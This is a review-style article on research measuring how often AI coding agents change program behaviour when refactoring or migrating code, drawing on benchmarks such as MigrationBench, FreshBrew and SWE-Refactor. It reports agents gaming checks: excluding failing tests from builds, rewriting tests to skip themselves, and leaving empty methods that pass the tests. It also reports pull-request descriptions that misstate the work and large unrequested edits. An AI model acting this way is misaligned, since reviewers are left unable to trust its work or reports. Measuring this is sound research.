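Dristi and Dwyer came closest to measuring how often a refactoring breaks its invariant. They used 364 Python exercises: 164 functions from HumanEval, 100 functions from MBPP and 100 complete programs from APPS. Six models rewrote each program twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, which gave 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer dropped those that didn't compile or took too long to run, and analysed the other 3,538. In their differential fuzzing, they counted a program and its rewritten version as not equivalent if the outputs differed even once.

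Of these, 933 (26%) changed the program's behaviour. The rate was 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 22% for Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5, 26% for CodeLlama, 34% for StarChat2 and 35% for Codestral.

Every prompt included an instruction to return the program unchanged if the model couldn't improve it safely, so a cautious model could have scored close to zero. But "safely" was the only hint that the results had to stay the same. The prompts used "optimize" or "simplify" rather than "refactor", so the study doesn't show whether models take more care when the verb itself implies that requirement.

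The average rate of changed behaviour was about 26% both when models were asked to make a program faster, which some readers may not consider refactoring, and when they were asked to simplify it. Individual models did differ between the two prompts. GPT-4o did worse with the speed prompt in all three collections (20% against 9% on HumanEval), so its rate for simplification alone is below 19%. Olmo-3 did worse when asked to simplify (44% against 28% on APPS).

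The exercises come with their own tests, which 202 of the 933 non-equivalent refactorings passed. If all the equivalent ones passed too, an approver who relied on the tests would have accepted 2,807 refactorings, about 7% of which had changed behaviour. APPS has about 21 tests per program and MBPP only three per function, but both sets of tests missed about 22% of the changes in behaviour. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests check the same paths through the code.

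The 26% rate may be too high or too low for today's agents. Several of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and each model answered once without running any code, whereas an agent can run the tests and correct its mistakes. But the programs were short exercises, and the rate rose from 22% for HumanEval's functions to 32% for APPS's complete programs. Dristi and Dwyer think the rate may be higher still for large projects, but they didn't test any. Counting the 830 dropped refactorings as failures would raise the rate to 40%, though a programmer would usually notice code that doesn't compile or finish running.

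*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) cites another study, of Java and Python programs, which also concluded that a change a model presents as a refactoring may not preserve behaviour.

### Large refactorings, checked with the project's own tests

Thillen and colleagues tested agents that could run commands and edit whole projects. Their benchmark of 100 large refactorings uses each project's existing tests to check behaviour, as follows:

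1. Run the test suite five times on the original code and five times on the human developers' refactored code, because some tests don't give the same result every time.
2. From these ten runs, take the lowest number of passing tests and the highest number of failing tests.
3. Accept the agent's version if it has at least that many passing tests and at most that many failing ones. If the test suite crashes, count it as having no passing tests.

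Suppose the ten runs of a shop's test suite give at least 988 passing tests and at most 12 failing ones. The rule accepts an agent's version with 990 passes and 10 failures. Because it compares only the counts, it would also accept a version that broke a test of invoice totals but fixed a test of date formats. It would reject a version that merged duplicate tests and so had fewer than 988 passes, even if the software behaved exactly as before.

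The baseline can be weak, because a project qualifies for the benchmark if at least 10 tests run and at least 30% of them pass. The average project, however, has more than 1,600 tests.

Agents may also edit the tests, and some tasks require it. One task moves the tests of Amazon's command-line tool to a different library for simulating parts of a program, which affects 178 test files. Liang and colleagues point out that when the refactored code is test code, the invariant may be what the tests check rather than how the application behaves. Counting passing tests is a poor way to check this, because an agent can weaken a test until it passes without lowering the count.

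The table shows the share of each model's patches (sets of edits) that passed, with the average number of changed lines in brackets. In the first column of results, the agent had a detailed description of the refactoring. In the other two it had only a short phrase, such as "Improve internal organization and naming", and either started editing immediately or wrote a plan first.

| Model | Detailed description | Short phrase, no plan | Short phrase, plan first |
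|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76% (1,980) | 87% (630) | 87% (1,670) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49% (1,000) | 71% (290) | 63% (300) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 47% (1,050) | 79% (330) | 66% (810) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% (1,520) | 66% (930) | 57% (2,240) |
| Qwen3 | 30% (1,130) | 58% (1,330) | 35% (730) |

With 100 tasks per model, most of these percentages have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. When the models were given detailed descriptions, GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead of the other four, but the differences between MiniMax M2.7, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance.

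Thillen and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's lead to its editing method. It made each change individually, while Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across many files. In a shop's software, for example, replacing "total" with "amount" everywhere would rename the intended variable but also change "Your total is €119.00" to "Your amount is €119.00" on the customer's invoice. In one benchmark task, which reorganises the Java testing library Mockito, Sonnet 4.5 ran such commands on every Java file in the test directory, and the project no longer compiled. GPT-5.2 edited the files one by one, and its version compiled.

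This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of case studies. Nobody reran Sonnet 4.5 without search-and-replace to see whether its pass rate improved. Blanket replacement also works well for some jobs. In one task, Sonnet 4.5 used a single kind of command to correctly replace an old way of writing a type in the Go programming language with a newer synonym across the project. Running the tests more often doesn't seem to explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.2 ran them less often than Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 did cost more, averaging $5.17 per task against $3.46 for Sonnet 4.5.

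The 24% of GPT-5.2's patches that failed also include an unknown number of unfinished ones. The benchmark stopped any run once it had spent $11 and tested whatever the agent had written by then. This happened to GPT-5.2 in 14 of the 100 tasks and to Sonnet 4.5 in three. A project with a half-finished rename will often not compile, even if each edit was right.

### Does planning first make refactoring safer?

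In these tests, writing a plan before editing did not raise any agent's pass rate. GPT-5.2's stayed at 87%, and the others fell by 8 to 23 points. Qwen3 had the largest drop, from 58% to 35%.

Thillen and colleagues attribute the lower pass rates to the larger scope of the planned changes. This fits GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Sonnet 4.5, whose patches became about 2.4 times as large and passed less often. It fits the other models less well, since GPT-5.2's patches grew even more with no drop in pass rate, MiniMax M2.7's stayed the same size, and Qwen3's shrank by almost half. So size can't be the whole reason, and the drops of 8 and 9 points may be partly chance.

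The high pass rates without a plan are also less impressive than they look, because the agents often changed very little. Asked to improve Mockito's organisation and naming, both GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly corrected misspelt names and left the structure alone. For Amazon's command-line tool, GPT-5.2 added a small file that made the old import statements work, but updated none of the 178 test files it was supposed to update. The original code always passes the benchmark's test rule, so an agent that hardly changes it is likely to pass too.

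A plan can help an agent attempt the right refactoring. GPT-5.2's score for matching the human refactoring rose from 7.9% to 15.1% when it planned first. However, planning also puts more code at risk without adding any check on it.

An agent can also change the wrong part of a project when the plan is vague about what to refactor. In one task, the agents had to "refactor" a web application's "routing system", which decides what to show for each address. The human developers had tidied the route names in the browser code, but Sonnet 4.5 restructured the routing on the server.

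### The same model on smaller jobs

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmellBench*, produced refactoring tasks by making good code worse. They had an agent insert "code smells", which are signs of poor structure, into seven popular Python projects. For example, it might give one class far too many jobs or scatter one decision across several files. They kept a case only if the worsened code still passed its tests, which left 294 cases, each involving about 230 lines and four files. Other agents then had 20 minutes to repair the structure. (Dinu and colleagues published a different benchmark with the same name.)

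The researchers counted a repair as preserving behaviour if it passed all the related tests, of which there were 23 on average. They tested two agent programs, OpenHands and Qwen Code, each with six models. The pass rate ranged from 53% for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 94% for Qwen Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was above 80% for nine of the 12 combinations. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between their pass rates are unreliable.

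Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 94% of these tasks but only 43% of the large refactorings in the table above. The human versions of the large refactorings changed more than ten times as many lines, and a whole test suite gives an agent many more chances to fail than 23 tests do. An approver who took 94% as the model's general reliability would greatly overestimate its reliability on a project-wide change.

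Passing the tests afterwards is weak evidence that the agent did the refactoring. With DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen Code passed 86% of the cases but identified the right class or method in only half of them. A language model scored how thoroughly each agent had removed the code smell, giving the best agent 50 out of 100 and the original clean code 97.

The agents struggled most with code smells spread across many files. Repairing a decision scattered through the project involved an average of 5.7 files, but Sonnet 4.5 changed only 2.7. Many of the failures were timeouts or incomplete repairs, so a failure doesn't always mean that the agent misunderstood what the code should do.

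### When a failure means unfinished work

Agents resolved at most 41.2% of the 170 refactoring tasks in *SWE-Bench ProMax*, which come from real projects in seven programming languages. An agent can fail a task without changing behaviour, for example by leaving the code alone, because it has to pass every test, including those that check whether it made the requested change.

The tasks are large, and the human solutions change an average of 11.5 source files and 262 lines. One task requires edits to 244 files of NASA's flight software framework F Prime so that they all use a new shared file. The six models worked in two scaffolds, which are programs that let a model read files and run commands. GPT-5.2 achieved the best result with a scaffold called OpenHands, resolving nearly twice as many tasks as it did with the simpler mini-swe-agent, where it resolved 21.8%.

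In the benchmark study, attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 failed mainly because the agents left the refactoring unfinished. About 90% of the human solutions changed no more than 20 files, while 90% of the agents' attempts changed no more than 10. The agents kept pace with the humans on changes of up to about five files. On larger changes, they often found and edited the central files correctly but stopped before updating everything that depended on them, such as callers and configuration files.

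An unfinished refactoring can break behaviour. If an agent renames the function that calculates an invoice total but updates only 10 of the 20 files that call it, the other 10 will fail when they run. If it moves every caller to a new function but leaves the old one in place, customers won't notice anything. Both attempts would fail a test suite that runs every caller and requires the old function to be gone, so the 58.8% can't be divided into broken and incomplete refactorings without looking at each one.

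Xu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *SWE-Refactor*, made this division partly possible by recording two results for each attempt. They collected 1,099 refactorings from 18 Java projects, each of which moves, extracts or merges a method (Java's name for a function), or combines two such changes. For each attempt, they checked whether the project still compiled and passed its tests, and whether RefactoringMiner, a tool that recognises refactorings in code, found the requested one. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the nine models that answered without acting as agents, had these results:

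| | Compiled and passed the tests | Didn't compile or failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Requested refactoring present | 457 | 217 |
| Requested refactoring absent | 97 | 328 |

When DeepSeek-V3 performed the requested refactoring, the project no longer compiled or failed a test in 217 of 674 cases (32%), compared with 31% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are closer to a violation rate than the overall failure rate of 58%, but they still mix broken code with code that runs but behaves differently. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's failures included undefined variables, values of the wrong type and methods moved to files that didn't exist. A compiler catches most such mistakes at once, but it wouldn't catch a change that made an invoice total a cent too low.

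In the 97 cases in the bottom row, the code passed the tests but did not contain the requested refactoring. When Xu and colleagues added a second copy of GPT-4o-mini to review the first copy's work, successes rose from 438 to 579, but some of the remaining failures were empty methods that compiled and passed the tests.

Xu and colleagues also tested an agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.1-Codex, on 200 of the refactorings. It succeeded on 151 (75.5%), including 83% of the single changes but only 13 of the 33 combined ones. With so few combined changes, the true success rate for them could be anywhere from about 25% to 56%. Most failures were mismatched edits, in which the agent made only part of a combined change or a different change from the one requested. In these cases the agent didn't follow its instructions, but it may not have changed what the software does.

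### Breaking other people's code

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares thousands of pull requests from AI agents with about a thousand from humans. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. All the pull requests were for Python projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub, and the agents were Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and OpenAI Codex.

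Their tool looked for possible breaking changes, such as removing a public function or changing the parameters that callers must supply. It checked 23,333 changes to individual files by agents and 36,991 by humans against 17 patterns. The table gives the share of these file changes with at least one possible breaking change.

| Purpose of the pull request | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
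| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Better performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents broke things less often than humans overall but more often when refactoring. The overall figures mostly compare work on new features, because at least 86% of the human file changes must have been feature work for the five human rates to average 7.40%. It would therefore be wrong to say that agents are less likely to break things at any given task. The other four purposes, including refactoring, together account for at most about 5,200 human file changes, so the human refactoring rate comes from a fairly small part of the data.

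The tool analyses only syntax, so it would miss the agent's change to the rounding in the shop's billing module, which alters the amounts but keeps the functions' names and parameters. The tool can also raise false alarms. Ferdous and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag functions that nobody outside the project uses. It examines separate fragments of each change, so it probably treats a function moved to another file as deleted, which could inflate the rate for refactoring in particular.

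Two of the researchers independently reviewed a random sample of 94 detections. One confirmed 90 and the other 88. This suggests that the tool usually applies its patterns correctly, but the review didn't measure how many breaking changes the tool missed.

A breaking change in a refactoring may also be intentional. Dig and Johnson found that in four Java systems, most changes that broke existing applications were refactorings. The tool can't determine whether the maintainers had agreed to a renaming, because it has no information about which observers the change was supposed to protect.

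The difference between 6.72% and 4.36% is suggestive, but Ferdous and colleagues don't give a margin of error for it. One renaming can affect dozens of files in a single pull request, so a few large changes could move either rate. People may also give agents different refactorings from the ones they do themselves. A stronger comparison would have agents and humans do the same refactorings, then run the applications that depend on the refactored code.

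### What each rate counts

All six studies use models at least half a year old. The newest model for which they give a release month is MiniMax M2.7, from March 2026. SWE Atlas, described earlier, included the later Claude Opus 4.7, but its figure of 60–80% is also a test pass rate, so it doesn't settle how often newer agents change behaviour without anyone noticing.

The table shows the failure rates that the six studies imply.

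| Study | What it counts | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Main limitation as a violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | Short programs rewritten by a model in one attempt | Any different output on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs | 19–35%, depending on the model | Leaves out code that didn't compile or finish |
| Thillen and colleagues | Large refactorings by agents with detailed descriptions | Fewer passing or more failing tests than the baseline | 24–70% | Includes unfinished work and misses untested behaviour |
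| Lin and colleagues | Small repairs by agents | Any failure in the related tests | 6–47% | Passes edits that leave the problem in place |
| *SWE-Bench ProMax* | Medium-sized refactorings by agents | Any failed test, including tests of the new structure | 59–81% | Counts unfinished work as failure |
| Xu and colleagues | Refactorings of Java methods | A failed build or test, or a missing refactoring | 25% for the agent, 58% or more for models alone | Counts the wrong refactoring as failure |
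| Ferdous and colleagues | Changed files in refactoring pull requests | A possible break in a public interface | 6.72% for agents, 4.36% for humans | Misses changes in results and flags intended breaks |

An average of these rates wouldn't estimate the probability of anything, because the studies use different units and definitions of failure. For the same edits, Ferdous and colleagues found possible breaking changes in 3.45% of the files that agents changed but in 11.3% of the agents' pull requests. An agent that leaves the code alone always passes under Thillen and colleagues' test rule but always fails in *SWE-Bench ProMax*. The average would also depend on how many easy and difficult tasks the researchers had chosen.

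A shop can measure the rate for its own billing software. It could have its agent redo 50 past refactorings, then run last year's orders through the old and new versions and count how many refactorings change an invoice. If none did, the shop could be about 95% confident that the agent changes invoices in fewer than 6% of similar jobs, at least for orders like last year's. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the scaffold, since changing only the scaffold nearly doubled GPT-5.2's results in *SWE-Bench ProMax*.

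## Do agents use the word "refactor" accurately?

Most of the failure rates above come from researchers who asked for a refactoring and then checked the result. A reviewer usually starts instead with a finished change and an agent's description of it, and has to decide how closely to look. The word "refactor" helps the reviewer decide only if it describes the change accurately.

An agent can call a change a refactoring even when it alters behaviour. Suppose a commit titled "Refactor tax calculation" moves the rounding step, so some customers pay a cent less. A reviewer who trusts the title assumes that the invoice amounts haven't changed, looks for clear names and leftover duplicates, and probably doesn't ask anybody who knows the tax rules.

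An agent can also refactor without mentioning it. Suppose a commit called "Fix refunds on discounted orders" also splits the billing module into four files. The reviewer rightly expects behaviour to change, but the hidden refactoring is now much harder to check. If the reviewer runs 10,000 old orders through both versions and 312 results differ, they have to work out which differences come from the fix and which are mistakes in the restructuring. If the agent had put the restructuring in its own commit, any difference in results before and after that commit would have exposed a mistake.

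### How well people label their commits

People set a low standard here, as Fowler's complaint about the misuse of the word suggests.

Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009), in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, compared commit messages with code changes by hand. Their sample was 2,788 commits to the programming editor Eclipse from developers who mainly maintained its refactoring tools and therefore knew what "refactor" meant. About 10% of the commit messages contained one of 13 keywords, such as "move" or "rename". A third party drew 20 commits with a keyword and 20 without, and two of the researchers examined the code without knowing which group each commit came from.

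| What the commit did | 20 commits with a keyword | 20 commits without |
|---|---|---|
| Only refactored | 6 | 0 |
| Refactored and changed behaviour | 5 | 6 |
| Changed behaviour without refactoring | 8 | 11 |
| Changed only spacing or comments | 1 | 3 |
| Total refactorings found | 63 | 112 |

Of the 20 commits with a keyword, 13 changed behaviour, but the sample is so small that the true share could be from about 43% to 82%. This share also isn't quite the rate of false labels, because the keywords are broader than "refactor", and somebody who writes "move the save button" hasn't promised to preserve behaviour.

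Hidden refactoring was common too. Commits without a keyword made up about 90% of the total and contained more refactorings on average than commits with one. If the samples are typical, more than 90% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention them.

Later work on human commits suggests the same. *How We Refactor and How We Document it?* (2020) tested whether commits labelled "refactor" contain more refactoring than other commits, and concluded that the word is not a good indicator of refactoring. *On the Documentation of Refactoring Types* (2021) cites evidence that developers often misuse refactoring terms, but adds that little is known about how well commit messages match the refactoring in the commits.

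*Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) had annotators read the 543 candidate commits that passed its automated checks, and they rejected 62 (11%) for doing more than refactoring. All 543 compiled before and after the change and left the tests unchanged, so the share of impure refactorings is probably higher among unfiltered commits.

### Refactoring that agents don't mention

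*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,998 commits by AI agents to 1,613 open-source Java projects. OpenAI Codex produced 89% of them, so the results mostly describe one agent. The researchers ran RefactoringMiner on every commit and found 51,412 refactorings. They counted a commit as stating an intent to refactor if it contained at least one refactoring and its message matched one of 87 wording patterns.

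By that test, 3,907 commits (26.1%) stated an intent to refactor. The other commits contained 18,801 refactorings, 36.6% of the total. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents often tidy nearby code while adding a feature or fixing a bug.

They also report that agents refactor far more heavily in commits that state the intent, but commits with no refactoring skew that comparison. Only 5,789 of all the commits contained any refactoring, so 9,209 of the 11,091 "other" commits contained none and lower that group's figures. The remaining 1,882 averaged about 10 refactorings each, against 8.3 in the commits that stated the intent. A few huge commits may inflate either average, but these figures don't suggest that agents keep unannounced refactoring small.

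The 36.6% probably understates how much refactoring would surprise a reviewer. The 87 patterns include "Refactor", but also any word beginning with "Fix", "Add" or "Chang". A commit titled "Fix refunds on discounted orders" that also splits the billing module would therefore count as announcing the split. Comparing the 36.6% with the Eclipse figure of over 90% doesn't show that agents are more open than people, because the Eclipse study used only 13 keywords.

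RefactoringMiner adds a different uncertainty because it recognises the form of an edit but doesn't test whether the program still behaves the same way. Changing a variable's type was the second most common operation in the commits with stated intent (6.8%). If an agent changed a price's type from decimal to integer, the tool could record a refactoring even though the shop's prices had lost their cents.

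Agents also combine more kinds of work in one pull request than developers do without them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 213 accepted pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 221 that the same developers had made without it. It found several purposes in 39.9% of the Claude Code requests and 12.2% of the others. Much of this mixing is harmless, because the most common combinations were tests with a feature, a refactoring or a bug fix, and new tests for a bug fix don't make the fix harder to check.

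### Refactoring mixed into bug fixes

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring Runaway*, studied how often agents refactor when nobody has asked them to. They used 128 reported issues from Java projects, all of them bug fixes, new features or optimisations. Three agent programs, each run with 12 language models, had attempted every issue and produced 3,691 usable patches. The researchers found at least one refactoring in 21.4% of the agents' patches and in 36.7% of the patches that human developers had written for the same issues. The human patches also contained more refactorings, 1.75 per patch against 0.66 for the agents.

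Agents mixed in refactoring less often than people did. The rate ranged from 11% for Doubao-1.5-pro to 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro across models, and from 15% for OpenHands to 26% for SWE-agent across agent programs. In one of the extreme cases, from a real project, an agent assigned to remove three lines of unused code produced 16,881 lines of structural changes in 89 files.

Tian and colleagues then asked whether the extra refactoring harmed the fixes. After controlling for issue difficulty, model and patch size, they found that the odds of a patch compiling were 58% lower if it contained a refactoring. For a patch that otherwise had a 50% chance of compiling, this would lower the chance to about 30%. They found no significant link between refactoring and whether the patch solved the issue. Patches that changed whole functions did worse on both measures, and patches with refactorings that removed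 something did better on both.

For example, an issue in the Java library Jackson required a second version of an existing function, with one extra input. Most agents added the new version next to the old one. One agent instead added the input to the old function, and the code no longer compiled because the parent class required the function in its original form. Opdyke's preconditions rule out this kind of edit.

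The link between refactoring and failed compilation may be partly an artefact of RefactoringMiner, the tool used to detect refactorings. In one case, an agent had pasted an unrelated test class over the top of a file, and RefactoringMiner recorded this as moving a class. A file damaged like that won't compile, but it would be odd to blame refactoring. The study judged correctness by the benchmark's tests, so it doesn't show how often a hidden refactoring changed behaviour that no test covers.

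The proposed remedy, RefUntangle, gives a language model the issue, the patch and a list of the patch's refactorings. The model judges whether each refactoring is necessary for the fix and whether it is safe, then rewrites the patch to remove the unnecessary ones and repair the unsafe ones. Tian and colleagues applied the rewriting step only to patches that hadn't solved the issue and had at least one refactoring that the model judged unnecessary or unsafe.

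| | Repaired by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Repaired by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 476 | 370 |
| Compiled before the repair | 94 (20%) | 70 (19%) |
| Compiled after the repair | 141 (30%) | 174 (47%) |
| Newly solved the issue | 6 (1.3%) | 16 (4.3%) |

On average, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19% to 38%, but only 2.8% of the patches solved their issue, so most of the repaired patches evidently had other faults. The researchers compared the repaired patches only with the originals. A second model asked to correct each patch, with no mention of refactoring, might have done as well.

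The model's judgements are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged problems in 71% of the patches it assessed and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, and the researchers didn't check a large sample of these verdicts by hand. The agents that wrote the original patches used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may mix in more or less refactoring.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A pull request's description can be wrong in other ways. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents on how well the description fitted the code. The score depends on whether the description's length is in proportion to the amount of changed code, whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, such as tests, and whether the wording suits the type of task. They flagged the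 requests with low scores and reported refactoring separately.

| | All pull requests | Refactoring pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as mismatched | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 54 of 1,553 (3.5%) |
| Most common mismatch | Claims changes that the agent didn't make (45.4%) | Leaves out significant changes (40.5%) |
| Accepted if flagged | 28.3% | 42.6% |
| Accepted if not flagged | 80.0% | 78.1% |
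| Average time to merge if flagged | 55.8 hours | 51.2 hours |
| Average time to merge if not flagged | 16.0 hours | 15.5 hours |

Annotators classified mismatches, including partial ones, by hand in a separate set of 432 pull requests. Across all tasks, the most common were leaving out significant changes (22.0% of the pull requests) and having placeholder or incomplete text (18.8%).

Refactoring had about twice the average mismatch rate, and only routine upkeep had a higher rate (4.0%). The true rates may be higher, because the score detected only 55% of the mismatches that annotators found in a test sample. About a quarter of the mismatches it flagged in that sample were false alarms.

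Much of the gap in acceptance between flagged and unflagged pull requests (28% against 80%) comes from GitHub Copilot, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers reject requests because of poor descriptions. Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 flagged requests, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Some may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress). Without Copilot, projects accepted 107 of the 172 flagged requests (62%), against about 82% of the unflagged ones. Gong and colleagues found that the link with acceptance remained after they allowed for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so some of the gap is probably real.

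An incomplete description of a refactoring should worry a reviewer more than an incomplete description of a feature, because it may omit a change in behaviour. It may instead omit only further restructuring, which matters less, and the study doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Behaviour changes that agents call refactoring

Researchers have measured hidden refactoring by agents, but apparently not how often agents call a change in behaviour a "refactor". Two figures could be mistaken for that rate.

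Horikawa and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort the 3,907 commits with a stated intent to refactor by motive, and it classed 446 of them (11.4%) as bug fixes. But the model was given only the titles, messages and types of refactoring, not the code. Many of the 446 may also have been explicitly labelled as fixes, since "Fix" was one of the patterns that counted as stating an intent to refactor. The researchers checked the model's sorting against human judgement, but left out the bug-fix category.

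The 3.5% mismatch rate for refactoring doesn't measure false labels either. An agent could fully describe its tidying, list the right files, use the word "refactor" throughout and still change the code's behavior by moving the rounding. Its pull request would get a good score.

The rate of possible breaking changes that Ferdous and colleagues found comes closer to measuring whether agents use the word accurately, but it covers only public interfaces. Dristi and Dwyer measured changes in behaviour, but in code that models had rewritten on request, where the agent had given no label to compare with the result.

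Researchers could get the missing figure by repeating the Eclipse study with agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues needed about six hours for 40 commits, so at that pace 100 commits labelled "refactor" would take about 15 hours and give a rate with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The researchers would also have to run the old and new versions on the same inputs, because a person reading the code can easily miss a moved rounding operation. They would need to count separately any commit whose message mentions a behaviour change.

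## What has happened when agents migrated code and data?

It is usually easy to check whether a code migration met its goal, for example by building the project on Java 17. Researchers have therefore given agents hundreds of projects to migrate and counted the successes. Nobody seems to have done the same for data migrations. The evidence on them consists of a few incidents, mostly described by the people who lost the data, and some laboratory experiments that only partly involve migration.

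### Upgrading Java projects

Java 8 came out in 2014, and many projects need changes before they run on a newer version. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, gathered 5,102 open-source Java 8 projects and picked 300 of the more complex ones for their experiments. An agent had to move each project to Java 17, and it succeeded if the result met four conditions:

1. The project builds and passes its tests on Java 17.
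2. The compiled files are in Java 17's format, so the agent hasn't quietly kept the old version.
3. The test functions have the same names as before.
4. At least as many tests run as before.

The last two conditions stop an agent from passing by deleting a failing test or switching it off in the build settings. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent met all four conditions in 71.7% of the projects.

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) used 228 projects that build on Java 8 but not on Java 17. Each had test coverage of at least 50%, meaning that its tests ran at least half of its lines of code. A migration succeeded if the project compiled, passed its original tests and lost no more than five percentage points of coverage. The table shows how the best success rates fell as the standard for success rose. The projects and models differ between the columns, so the figures are comparable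 only within a column.

| Standard | Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | May and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The code compiles | 97.7% | 79.8% |
| It also passes the tests | Not given separately | 63.2% |
| The tests or their coverage also survive | 71.7% | 52.3% |

Gemini's migrations passed the tests in about 144 projects, but about 25 of these failed the coverage rule. May and colleagues examined 50 migration attempts by hand and found that legitimate changes always lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points. Whenever coverage fell by more than five points, the agent had taken a shortcut. Many shortcuts lowered coverage by less than that, so some probably passed the rule.

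In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed a project's build settings to exclude the two tests that failed. In another, GPT-4.1 rewrote a test so that it skips itself on newer versions of Java. In a third, after OpenAI's o3-mini updated a shop-like application, the order-shipping component failed at run time. The application caught the error and wrote it to a log, so the test still passed, and only the fall in coverage revealed the fault. The agent had accepted the passing test without reading the log, though it hadn't removed anything.

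The rules in *MigrationBench* would catch the excluded tests, because fewer tests would run. They would probably miss the test that skips itself, because it keeps its name and still counts as a test. Existing tests are also weak evidence in many projects, since half of the 300 projects had eight test cases or fewer.

Liu and colleagues also set a stricter goal that required every library a project used to be on its latest major version. An agent whose instructions mentioned only Java 17 met this goal in 15.3% of the projects. Instructions to update the libraries raised the rate to 45.7%, and a tool for looking up current versions raised it to 53.3%. The first agent could leave libraries out of date without violating its instructions, because "migrate to Java 17" doesn't specify their versions. If the libraries also need updating, the plan has to include that explicitly.

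Other researchers protect the tests more directly. In *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a benchmark of Python library upgrades, the agent's editing tool returns an error if the agent tries to change a test file. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which covers translation between programming languages, hides the tests from the agents. Agents passed nearly all of its tests on small projects but an average of 15.3% on large ones.

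### Replacing the technology under a whole project

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 larger migrations. Seven change the programming language, for example from C to Rust, and seven replace a framework, the ready-made code on which programmers build an application. The others move a program to a new platform or replace its build tools. Agents had 6 to 30 hours per task. Eight models, in 26 configurations overall, attempted all 20 tasks, for a total of 520 runs.

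Each run had to pass three stages:

1. A language model reads both versions and judges whether the old technology is really gone.
2. The new version has to give the same results as the original on a fixed set of checks, about 6,500 per task on average. A single difference is a failure.
3. Six other agents each spend an hour looking for a difference that the fixed checks missed. They can reject the migration only with a test that passes on the original and fails on the new version.

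| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Not migrated, and at least one fixed check failed | 150 |
| Not migrated, but every fixed check passed | 30 |
| Migrated, but at least one fixed check failed | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed check, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, completed five of the 20 tasks. Thirteen of the tasks were not completed by any model. Build tools were easier to replace (6 of 78 runs accepted) than programming languages (4 of 182).

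The 28 accepted runs (5.4%) were flawless migrations, a stricter standard than many teams apply. Of the 340 runs that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, and 18 runs across the study failed exactly one check. But the failed checks weren't trivial. Several models moved a website to a new framework and changed the address where visitors to its home page end up, which breaks existing bookmarks. Several others rebuilt the Python library PyCryptodome with an empty description, which would have left its public page blank. A reviewer might accept a blank page until the next release, but would need to know about it first.

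The 60 runs in the fourth row matter most to anyone who relies on tests. These migrations had matched the original on thousands of recorded results, yet another agent still found a difference within an hour, typically in about 17 minutes. In one, the migrated version of a file server for software packages handled an upload differently from the original when the request contained an extra space. In another, the migrated version of the database program SQLite left behind a temporary file that the original deletes. Under Hyrum's law, somebody may depend on undocumented details like these.

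The first stage is more open to dispute, because a model makes the judgement. Two human researchers who reviewed 156 of the runs agreed with the model on 90%, and the model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. Its standard for migration was also demanding. It rejected five Rust translations of the text converter cmark that passed every fixed check, because they copied the C code statement by statement, including its manual memory management. Those translations would disappoint a team that wanted Rust for its memory safety, but a team that wanted a faithful starting point for later work might prefer them.

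### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Programmers release memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler would have rejected many of those mistakes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted a faithful translation as a starting point. He is an interested party, because he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

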